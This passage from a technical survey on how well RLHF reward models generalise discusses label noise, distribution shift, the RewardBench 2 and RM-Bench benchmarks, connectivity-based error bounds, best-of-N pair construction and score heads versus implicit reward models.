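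Noise in the training labels can also affect accuracy and the average score gap differently. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models on the human-labelled dataset of Bai and colleagues after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half the pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. One model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap shrank steadily as more pairs were swapped.

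The pairwise loss largely explains why swapped labels can shrink the gap between two responses' rewards without changing their order. If 75% of labellers prefer one response, swapping 10% of the labels lowers its share of wins to 70%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 60%. The reward gap that minimizes the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.85 and then to 0.41, but the same response still ranks higher. A developer who tracks only ranking accuracy could therefore miss a serious fault in the labels.

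Swapping half the labels left nothing about preference to learn, but the resulting scores still followed response length. This is a good reason to report the model's accuracy alongside how well length alone predicts the test labels.

### New labellers, prompts and response sources

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) ran the classic test of whether reward models transfer between labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Over three random seeds, accuracy fell from 72.4 ± 0.4% on the training groups to 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out. The drop is small, but probably real if those ranges are standard errors.

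The test was an easy one because every labeller had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. The team also hired labellers who had not been screened, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the training group did. They liked the finished language models about as much as the original labellers did, but that doesn't measure how well the reward models predicted their choices. The *WorldPM* results on forum votes and Arena users suggest that a larger change of labellers can have a greater effect.

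Accuracy drops more when the responses come from a new source. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) cites figures from Stiennon and colleagues for a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters. It agreed with human labellers on 69.7 ± 1.1% of pairs when the summaries came from a model trained on human-written summaries, and on 62.3 ± 2.1% when they came from a model trained with human feedback. The second set matters most in reinforcement learning. But people may also have found these better summaries harder to tell apart, which would lower the maximum agreement a reward model could reach, so this could explain some of the drop. Measuring how often labellers agree with each other on each set would show how much.

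Changing only the wording of responses also lowers accuracy. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses, the accuracy of the ordinary reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback fell from 75.2% to 66.5%. In an experiment described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), replacing some words with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Paraphrasing is the better test, because random words can damage a good response enough to make the label wrong.

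Very high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of accuracy on other subjects. Razin and colleagues also trained on RewardMATH, whose labels depend on whether a solution is correct. Accuracy was 97.1% on held-out pairs from that dataset and 50.5% on general chat and code, no better than guessing. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports a similar drop in reward models for images and text, each trained on one of three datasets and tested on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the training dataset's own test pairs and 68.1% on the others. Models trained on one of the datasets, POVID, scored 100% on its test pairs and as low as 47.8% on the other datasets. Perfect accuracy on held-out preference pairs should make a developer suspect that a superficial feature predicts the label.

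Training on more varied responses may help with new sources, but not necessarily with new tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work, labelled by whether the agent succeeded. It measured the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one. For an agent outside the training data, training on two agents' runs instead of one raised this chance from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the trained model did no better than an untrained one, however many benchmarks it had trained on. These results are only suggestive for reward models because the labels recorded success, not human preferences.

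### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six parts, and about 70% of them come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. They did not ask people which response they preferred. In the factuality part, two language models had to agree on whether each response was accurate. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and the mathematics labels came from majority voting followed by a manual check. For safety, GPT-4o applied written rules and people verified the results. In the Focus part, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt.

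Accuracy in those five parts, where chance is 25%, looks low next to pairwise accuracy. If a model's scores for the responses are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly picks the right response out of four only about 61% of the time.

The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers' scores is larger than the gaps among the right answers' scores. This part therefore tests the size of the score gaps as well as the order of the answers.

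### What RM-Bench measures

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates substance from style by presenting a correct and an incorrect response to each of about 1,300 prompts in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. People checked the facts in the chat responses, while code and mathematics were checked with tests and answer keys. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in the three easy pairs, the same style in the three normal pairs, and a less elaborate style in the three hard pairs. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on each kind.

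In one example about Schrödinger's cat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a correct sentence about superposition a score of 4.48. It gave the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" a score of 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence a score of 4.66.

This effect can be strong. Xie and colleagues' baseline, a small model trained with the plain pairwise loss on Unified-Feedback's mixed labels, scored 84.6% on easy pairs, 59.5% on normal pairs and 29.5% on hard pairs. The effect isn't visible in the overall score of 57.9%, since a model that had learned only style would score 100%, 50% and 0%, for an average of 50%.

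To estimate roughly how much style counts, suppose that the score gaps on normal pairs follow a normal distribution and that a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus. The average effect of correctness is then 0.24 standard deviations, based on the normal pairs. The style bonus, calculated from either the easy or the hard pairs, is 0.78, more than three times as large. For the best model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, which scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs, the two effects are about equal.

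The same baseline averaged 33.9% on the five parts of RewardBench 2 that have four choices, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the original RewardBench, Xie and colleagues' two baselines trained on this data averaged 72% and 75%. How well trained a new reward model looks can therefore depend heavily on the benchmark.

### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

Reward models that score higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark also tend to select better responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average results on these tests was 0.87.

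The scores were a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, a very low score predicted poor results, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply if the reward model and the language model had different starting points, or if the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model. There is less evidence for RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and results after PPO, but they tested only four reward models, and the p-value was 0.07.

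## When a model will rank unseen pairs correctly

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs shows how often it ranks new pairs correctly. Predicting whether it will rank a particular pair correctly requires knowing the true difference in reward between the two responses and the error in the model's estimate of that difference. If the error is smaller than the difference, the ranking is correct.

Suppose labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They compare response A with B 400 times and B with C 400 times, and both sets of results are close to even. With n labels near even odds, the best-fitting gap between two responses' rewards has a standard error of 2/√n, so each of these gaps has a standard error of 0.1. Nobody has compared A with C, so the estimate of that gap is the sum of the other two, with a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. If the true gap is 0.2, this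 estimate has the right sign about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for an estimate from 400 direct comparisons of A and C.

Longer chains make ranking errors more likely. If two responses are connected by ten links of 400 comparisons each, the standard error is 0.32, and responses with a true gap of 0.2 are ranked correctly only 74% of the time. A larger true gap easily makes up for a weak link, though. If A and C differ by 1 instead of 0.2, the standard error of the two-link estimate is still 0.15, and a wrong order is almost impossible.

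The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because an error that widens the gap leaves the order correct. In the first example, the error is smaller than 0.2 only 84% of the time, but the model ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time.

### Connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) builds a general theory on this condition. Developers can't choose the true gaps without changing the preferences they want to teach, but they can reduce the error by choosing which responses to compare. The theory measures the quality of that choice with a number called connectivity.

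Take any two models, f and g, of the kind the developer is training. Compare their score gaps on the training pairs and on the test pairs:

connectivity = lowest possible value of (average of (f's gap − g's gap)² on training pairs) / (the same average on test pairs)

A low value means that two models can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test pairs, so the labels can't settle which of them is right. (This is the form the researchers use in their later work. The original divides by the variance of the difference in scores, which changes the result only by a constant factor for randomly drawn test pairs.)

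In the example with A, B and C, two models could differ by 1 on A against B and by 1 on B against C, and therefore by 2 on A against C. Their average squared difference is 1 on the training pairs and, if all three pairs are equally common in the test, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 on the test pairs. The ratio of training to test is 0.5, and no other disagreement gives a lower ratio, so the connectivity is 0.5. Comparing all three pairs equally often in training raises it to 1. If 99% of the training comparisons are A against B and 1% are B against C, it falls to 0.015.

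The calculation uses which responses labellers see together, not which response they prefer. A developer can therefore estimate connectivity before paying for any labels.

### The error bound

For models that can represent the true scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

average squared error of the gap on test pairs ≤ (1/λ) × (1/c) × (R + M√(ln(2/δ)/n))

- λ is the connectivity.
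- n is the number of labelled pairs, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models of this kind can fit random labels. A more flexible model has a larger R, and more data usually reduces it.
- c equals σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), where B is the largest score a model can give. It measures how sharply the loss curves at the largest possible gap.
- M is another constant that depends on B.

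The bound doubles when connectivity halves. It is too loose to predict how many pairs a developer needs. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the squared error in the example with A, B and C shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Widening the range of possible scores from between −1 and 1 to between −5 and 5 also reduces the constant c from 0.105 to 0.000045, which makes the bound more than 2,000 times looser.

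A second bound turns the average squared error, E, into accuracy. Pick any threshold k. A pair with a true gap of at least k can come out in the wrong order only if its error is at least k, and at most a share E/k² of the pairs can have errors that large. Therefore

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − E/k²

Suppose E is 0.01 and 90% of the test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5. Accuracy is then at least 0.90 − 0.01/0.25, or 86%. If halving the connectivity doubled E, the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 82%.

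Both bounds describe the model with the lowest training loss. They don't say whether gradient descent has reached it.

### Connectivity in practice

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on 16 made-up items, with labels simulated from known scores. Connectivity fell when the rejected items were very easy or very hard to tell from the chosen ones, and accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which makes sense because connectivity describes the worst case. Choosing the rejected items to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps between true scores were large.

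They then trained four linear score heads on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, which a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 had relabelled.

| Training data | Source of training labels | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
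| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety annotations | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Reddit votes | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest average gap but does better than the two safety-related datasets, and the researchers credit its higher connectivity for this. They say UltraFeedback does better than SHP because UltraFeedback's gaps are larger.

Four datasets are too few to establish this. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but no better accuracy. The table also uses the trained models' gaps, whereas the theory uses the true gaps, so a large value could simply mean that a model is overconfident. UltraFeedback may lead because its AI-generated labels agree with Skywork's preferences more often than Reddit votes do. Connectivity wouldn't reflect that difference because it doesn't depend on the labels.

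### When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model

The error bound assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, meaning that some set of true scores gives the right probability for every pair that labellers compare.

Pukdee and colleagues identify one way of collecting data that ensures this. For each prompt, draw the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response from another, independently of each other. The score that fits is then

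score = ln(probability of drawing the response as chosen / probability of drawing it as rejected)

For example, suppose response A has a 6% chance of being the chosen response and a 2% chance of being the rejected one, while B has a 3% chance of each. A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, and B's is 0. A pair with A chosen and B rejected has probability 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, and the reverse has probability 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. A is therefore chosen in three out of four pairs of A and B, which equals σ(ln 3).

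The researchers warn that the model may fit poorly when the two responses in a pair depend strongly on each other, as when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. In support of this, they prove only that whenever preferences fit the model, some independent process would produce the same preferences. This doesn't rule out a good fit when the responses are dependent. If a labeller chooses between two random responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the model fits perfectly, even though the chosen and rejected responses are dependent because whether a response is chosen depends on its rival.

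### What the loss recovers when no scores fit

When no scores fit exactly, minimising the pairwise loss finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. If labellers prefer one response with probability q and the model predicts p, the pair's expected loss exceeds its floor, H(q), by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the KL divergence between the two probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that training minimises its average over the compared pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The trained model therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects as well as on what people prefer.

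The closest Bradley-Terry model can rank a pair wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three items whose true order is A, B, C. With one choice of numbers, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C about 60% of the time and B beats C about 88% of the time. If labellers compare each pair 1,000 times, A wins about 1,197 comparisons, B about 1,282 and C about 521. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their total wins, so it puts B first, with fitted scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

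Neither more labels in the same proportions nor more training corrects the order, but changing the proportions can. If labellers compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted model ranks A first.

Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. The difference between A and C may be large but hard to notice, so the votes are close to even, as they would be for two equally good responses. The labels alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. If labellers notice only half as much of a difference, the minimum number of labels needed to find the better response roughly quadruples.

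Response times might help a model rank unseen pairs correctly. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people picked the bar whose angle was closer to a target. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. The study doesn't show whether this also works for judgements about text.

Xing also tested whether one score per chatbot could explain human votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. If one score per chatbot were enough, the log odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. The part of the log odds that broke this rule accounted for 4.2% of their variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where one score per chatbot was enough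 (p = 0.008).

That is good evidence of a misfit, but the misfit is very small. After a rough correction for noise, it adds about 0.001 to the pairwise loss. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. Combining votes from many prompts could also create loops, even if the votes on each prompt fitted the model perfectly. A reward model scores each response to each prompt separately, so the Arena result doesn't show that a single score per response is inadequate.

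Pukdee and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to separate the error that more data can remove from the error that remains. They drew one set of labels from a Bradley-Terry model and another from preferences altered so that this model was still the closest Bradley-Terry fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the trained networks approached the same scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second.

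### Linear models

With a linear head on a frozen backbone, ordinary statistics gives the error directly. Let x be the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's, let S be the average of xxᵀ over the training pairs, and let z be the same difference for a new pair. With many labels near even odds, the standard error of the new pair's gap is

2√(zᵀS⁻¹z / n)

The error is large when the new pair differs in a direction in which the training pairs vary little.

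In the earlier three-pair example, two thirds of the pairs differ by (3, 1) in length and correctness, and one third differ by (−1, 1). With 400 pairs in the same proportions and labels close to even, the standard error is 0.05 for a new pair that differs by one unit of length and 0.13 for one that differs by one unit of correctness. Estimating the effect of correctness as precisely as that of length would take about six times as many pairs.

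Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied guarantees for linear reward models in 2023. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem from that work to warn that if some responses almost never appear in the comparisons, choosing responses by the best-fitting scores may not approach the best choice even as the data grows.

These results concern the best-fitting model, and the formula doesn't include the number of updates. With a linear head and noisy labels, gradient descent eventually reaches that model because the loss has no other minimum.

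### Deep networks

Luo and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks. They measure regret, the average true score lost by picking the response that the model scores highest instead of the truly best one. Their guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- Each prompt is a point in a d-dimensional cube, and the possible responses form a fixed list.
- Labellers follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, applied to true scores within a fixed range.
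- The true scores change smoothly with the prompt. A number β measures the smoothness, roughly as the number of derivatives that exist.
- Comparisons link every response to the others often enough.

Preferences must also be clear-cut, meaning that for most prompts the best response beats each rival with a probability well above one half. The share of prompts on which this probability is less than t above one half may be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), where a larger α means clearer preferences. Halving t halves this limit for α = 0.5 but divides it by 16 for α = 0.8.

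Under these assumptions, the best-fitting network of a suitable size has a regret of at most about

n^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

times a constant, ignoring logarithms. The next table works this out for ten dimensions and β = 2.

| Clarity of preferences, α | Exponent of n | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | −1/21 | 2.1 million times as much |
| 0.5 | −1/14 | 16,384 times as much |
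| Close to 1 | −1/7 | 128 times as much |

When preferences are clear, a model can make moderate errors in its scores and still pick the right response. This part of the theory applies to any method of estimating scores, not only to deep networks.

Even the table's best row is discouraging, and real representations have thousands of dimensions. At d = 4,096, with β = 2 and the clearest preferences, halving the bound would take 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much data. Real reward models learn from far less, so the guarantee can't explain their success. They may succeed because the preferences depend on only a few directions in the representation, which pretraining has already made easy to find. The theorem doesn't include pretraining, and it requires a network whose depth grows roughly with √n, while a developer's backbone has a fixed depth.

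The theorem again concerns the best-fitting network, and Luo and colleagues leave optimisation out of scope. In their experiments, they trained networks on 16,384 synthetic comparisons with ten-dimensional prompts and two possible responses. As network size increased, regret fell and then rose, but it stayed close to its minimum over a wide range of sizes. Regret was higher and varied more between runs when a larger share of the comparisons were close to 50–50.

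### Choosing pairs by best-of-N sampling

Developers often create pairs by sampling N responses from a language model, then labeling the best one as chosen and one of the others as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, a second 2026 paper by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, examines how N affects the true gap and connectivity.

The calculation is simplest if the rejected response is an independent sample from the same language model. It can then sometimes be better than the chosen one. The chosen and rejected responses are independent, so the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose that a share F of the model's responses are no better than the first response in a pair, a share G are no better than the second, and no single response is very likely. The gap that the data teaches is then

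(N − 1) × ln(F / G)

The difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses depends on how the responses rank among the samples, not on how much better one is than the other. The model still orders every pair correctly.

| N | Gap between the 90th and 60th percentiles | Chance that both responses are below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 6.08 | 0.0008% |

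A larger N widens every gap but reduces connectivity, because comparisons between ordinary responses become very rare. At N = 16, only about one pair in 131,000 has both responses in the bottom half, so the training data contains almost no direct evidence for ranking mediocre and bad responses.

In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N samples, either at random or by picking the worst, so the chosen response is always the better one according to the judge. As with the rarely compared option in the overfitting example, no finite gap between the two scores minimises the loss. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the best-fitting model approaches the one for independent samples as N grows.

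They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. In a synthetic test, larger Ns did better with few pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat them with 8,192 pairs or more. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

The test on real text supports only half of this advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, Skywork-Reward-V2 labelled them, and the researchers trained a linear head on a frozen backbone. With few pairs, a larger N again gave higher accuracy. With many pairs, a small N matched the accuracy of a larger N but never exceeded it. For example, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 2 setting needs half as many generated responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768.

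The advice for scarce labels also depends on how one counts the labels. The researchers write that a tournament finds the best of N responses in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs with N = 16 require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if a person can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as may be possible with images. Otherwise, it makes sense to train on the tournament's other comparisons too.

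The formula for the gap also suggests changing which responses the language model produces, because two responses are easier to rank when more of the sampled responses fall between them. For safety, this means including mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and good ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. The results in mathematics are harder to interpret. The researchers had recommended including many nearly correct solutions, but accuracy improved when they removed some of the responses with middling scores. They explain this by noting that the model's responses already scored about as high as the correct solutions in the test, but this explanation still needs to be checked.

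### Score heads and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues prove a guarantee for reward models trained by gradient descent. They compare a model with a score head to an implicit one, which derives its score from the language model's own probabilities. The theorem assumes that the backbone stays frozen, every response is a single token, both models can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test responses are tokens that never occur as responses in training.

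Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% throughout training. A language model's output layer has a separate weight vector for each token, and the score gap between two one-token responses depends only on those two tokens' vectors. Each update therefore changes only the vectors of the tokens it trains on. All implicit scores start at zero, so the gap between two unseen tokens stays at zero.

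A score head uses the same weights for every response. As training continues, its direction approaches that of the limiting head described earlier, and after enough updates it correctly ranks every test pair that the limiting head ranks correctly. Generalisation therefore depends on whether the backbone arranges unseen responses in the same way as the training responses.

The researchers checked this condition in their experiment with agreeing and disagreeing responses. The limiting head correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for instruction-tuned backbones and about 97% of them for backbones that were only pretrained. This fits the results for the trained score heads, which ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, even though the responses were longer than one token and training changed the backbone.

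A test on mathematics shows the same contrast. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models did as well as the score-head models on held-out pairs. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which have similar content but different wording, the score-head models ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit ones 51.5%. The theorem doesn't explain why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback's general conversations.

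Razin and colleagues also showed that an implicit model does not have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, which rules out a popular explanation for why it does worse. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model reached 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly above the score head's 98.0%, but could not produce any correct routes.

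The guarantee for score heads holds only after some number of updates, which the theorem doesn't specify. In the three-pair example, the head ranks every training pair correctly after three updates. The limiting head uses correctness alone, so it correctly ranks a new pair in which the better response is one unit more correct but two units shorter. The trained head gets this pair wrong until the eighth update. If the better response is ten units shorter instead, the trained head takes more than 200 updates to rank the pair correctly.

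The assumption of a perfect fit is also doubtful for human labels. A linear head can usually fit purely random labels perfectly only if there are no more than about two pairs per dimension, or about 8,200 pairs for a 4,096-dimensional representation. It can perfectly fit somewhat larger datasets if the labels are partly predictable, but with a frozen backbone, enough noisy labels make a perfect fit impossible. The best-fitting weights are then finite, and the error formula for linear models applies instead.

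### Before training reaches the best fit

A model can rank a pair wrongly early in training even with unlimited data that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.4 and −1.2, and labellers compare A with B and B with C equally often. A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 83% of the time. The best-fitting scores match the true ones. But if each item has its own score and all scores start at zero, the many wins over C first push B's score above A's. With small steps, A overtakes B only when the learning rate times the number of updates reaches about 5. A developer who stops training before then gets A and B in the wrong order.

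Connectivity helps explain the delay. In this example, while the gaps are small, the model learns the difference between B and the average of A and C three times as fast as the difference between A and C. The difference between A and C also gives the lowest ratio in the definition of connectivity. Poorly connected differences are therefore both the noisiest and the slowest to learn. For a linear head, the same is true of directions in which the representations of the training pairs vary little.

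Stopping early keeps the model from fitting the noise in these slow directions, but it also means the model learns the real preferences in them too weakly. The bounds from Pukdee and colleagues and from Luo and colleagues include only the noise, because they assume that training has found the best fit. Extending them to early training would require including the number of updates and, for a full reward model, the changes in the backbone that alter the tangent kernel.

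A frozen backbone would allow a simpler test. Researchers could use the unlabelled pairs to find the directions with the least variation, then test at each checkpoint whether pairs that differ mainly in those directions are the last ones the model learns to rank correctly.
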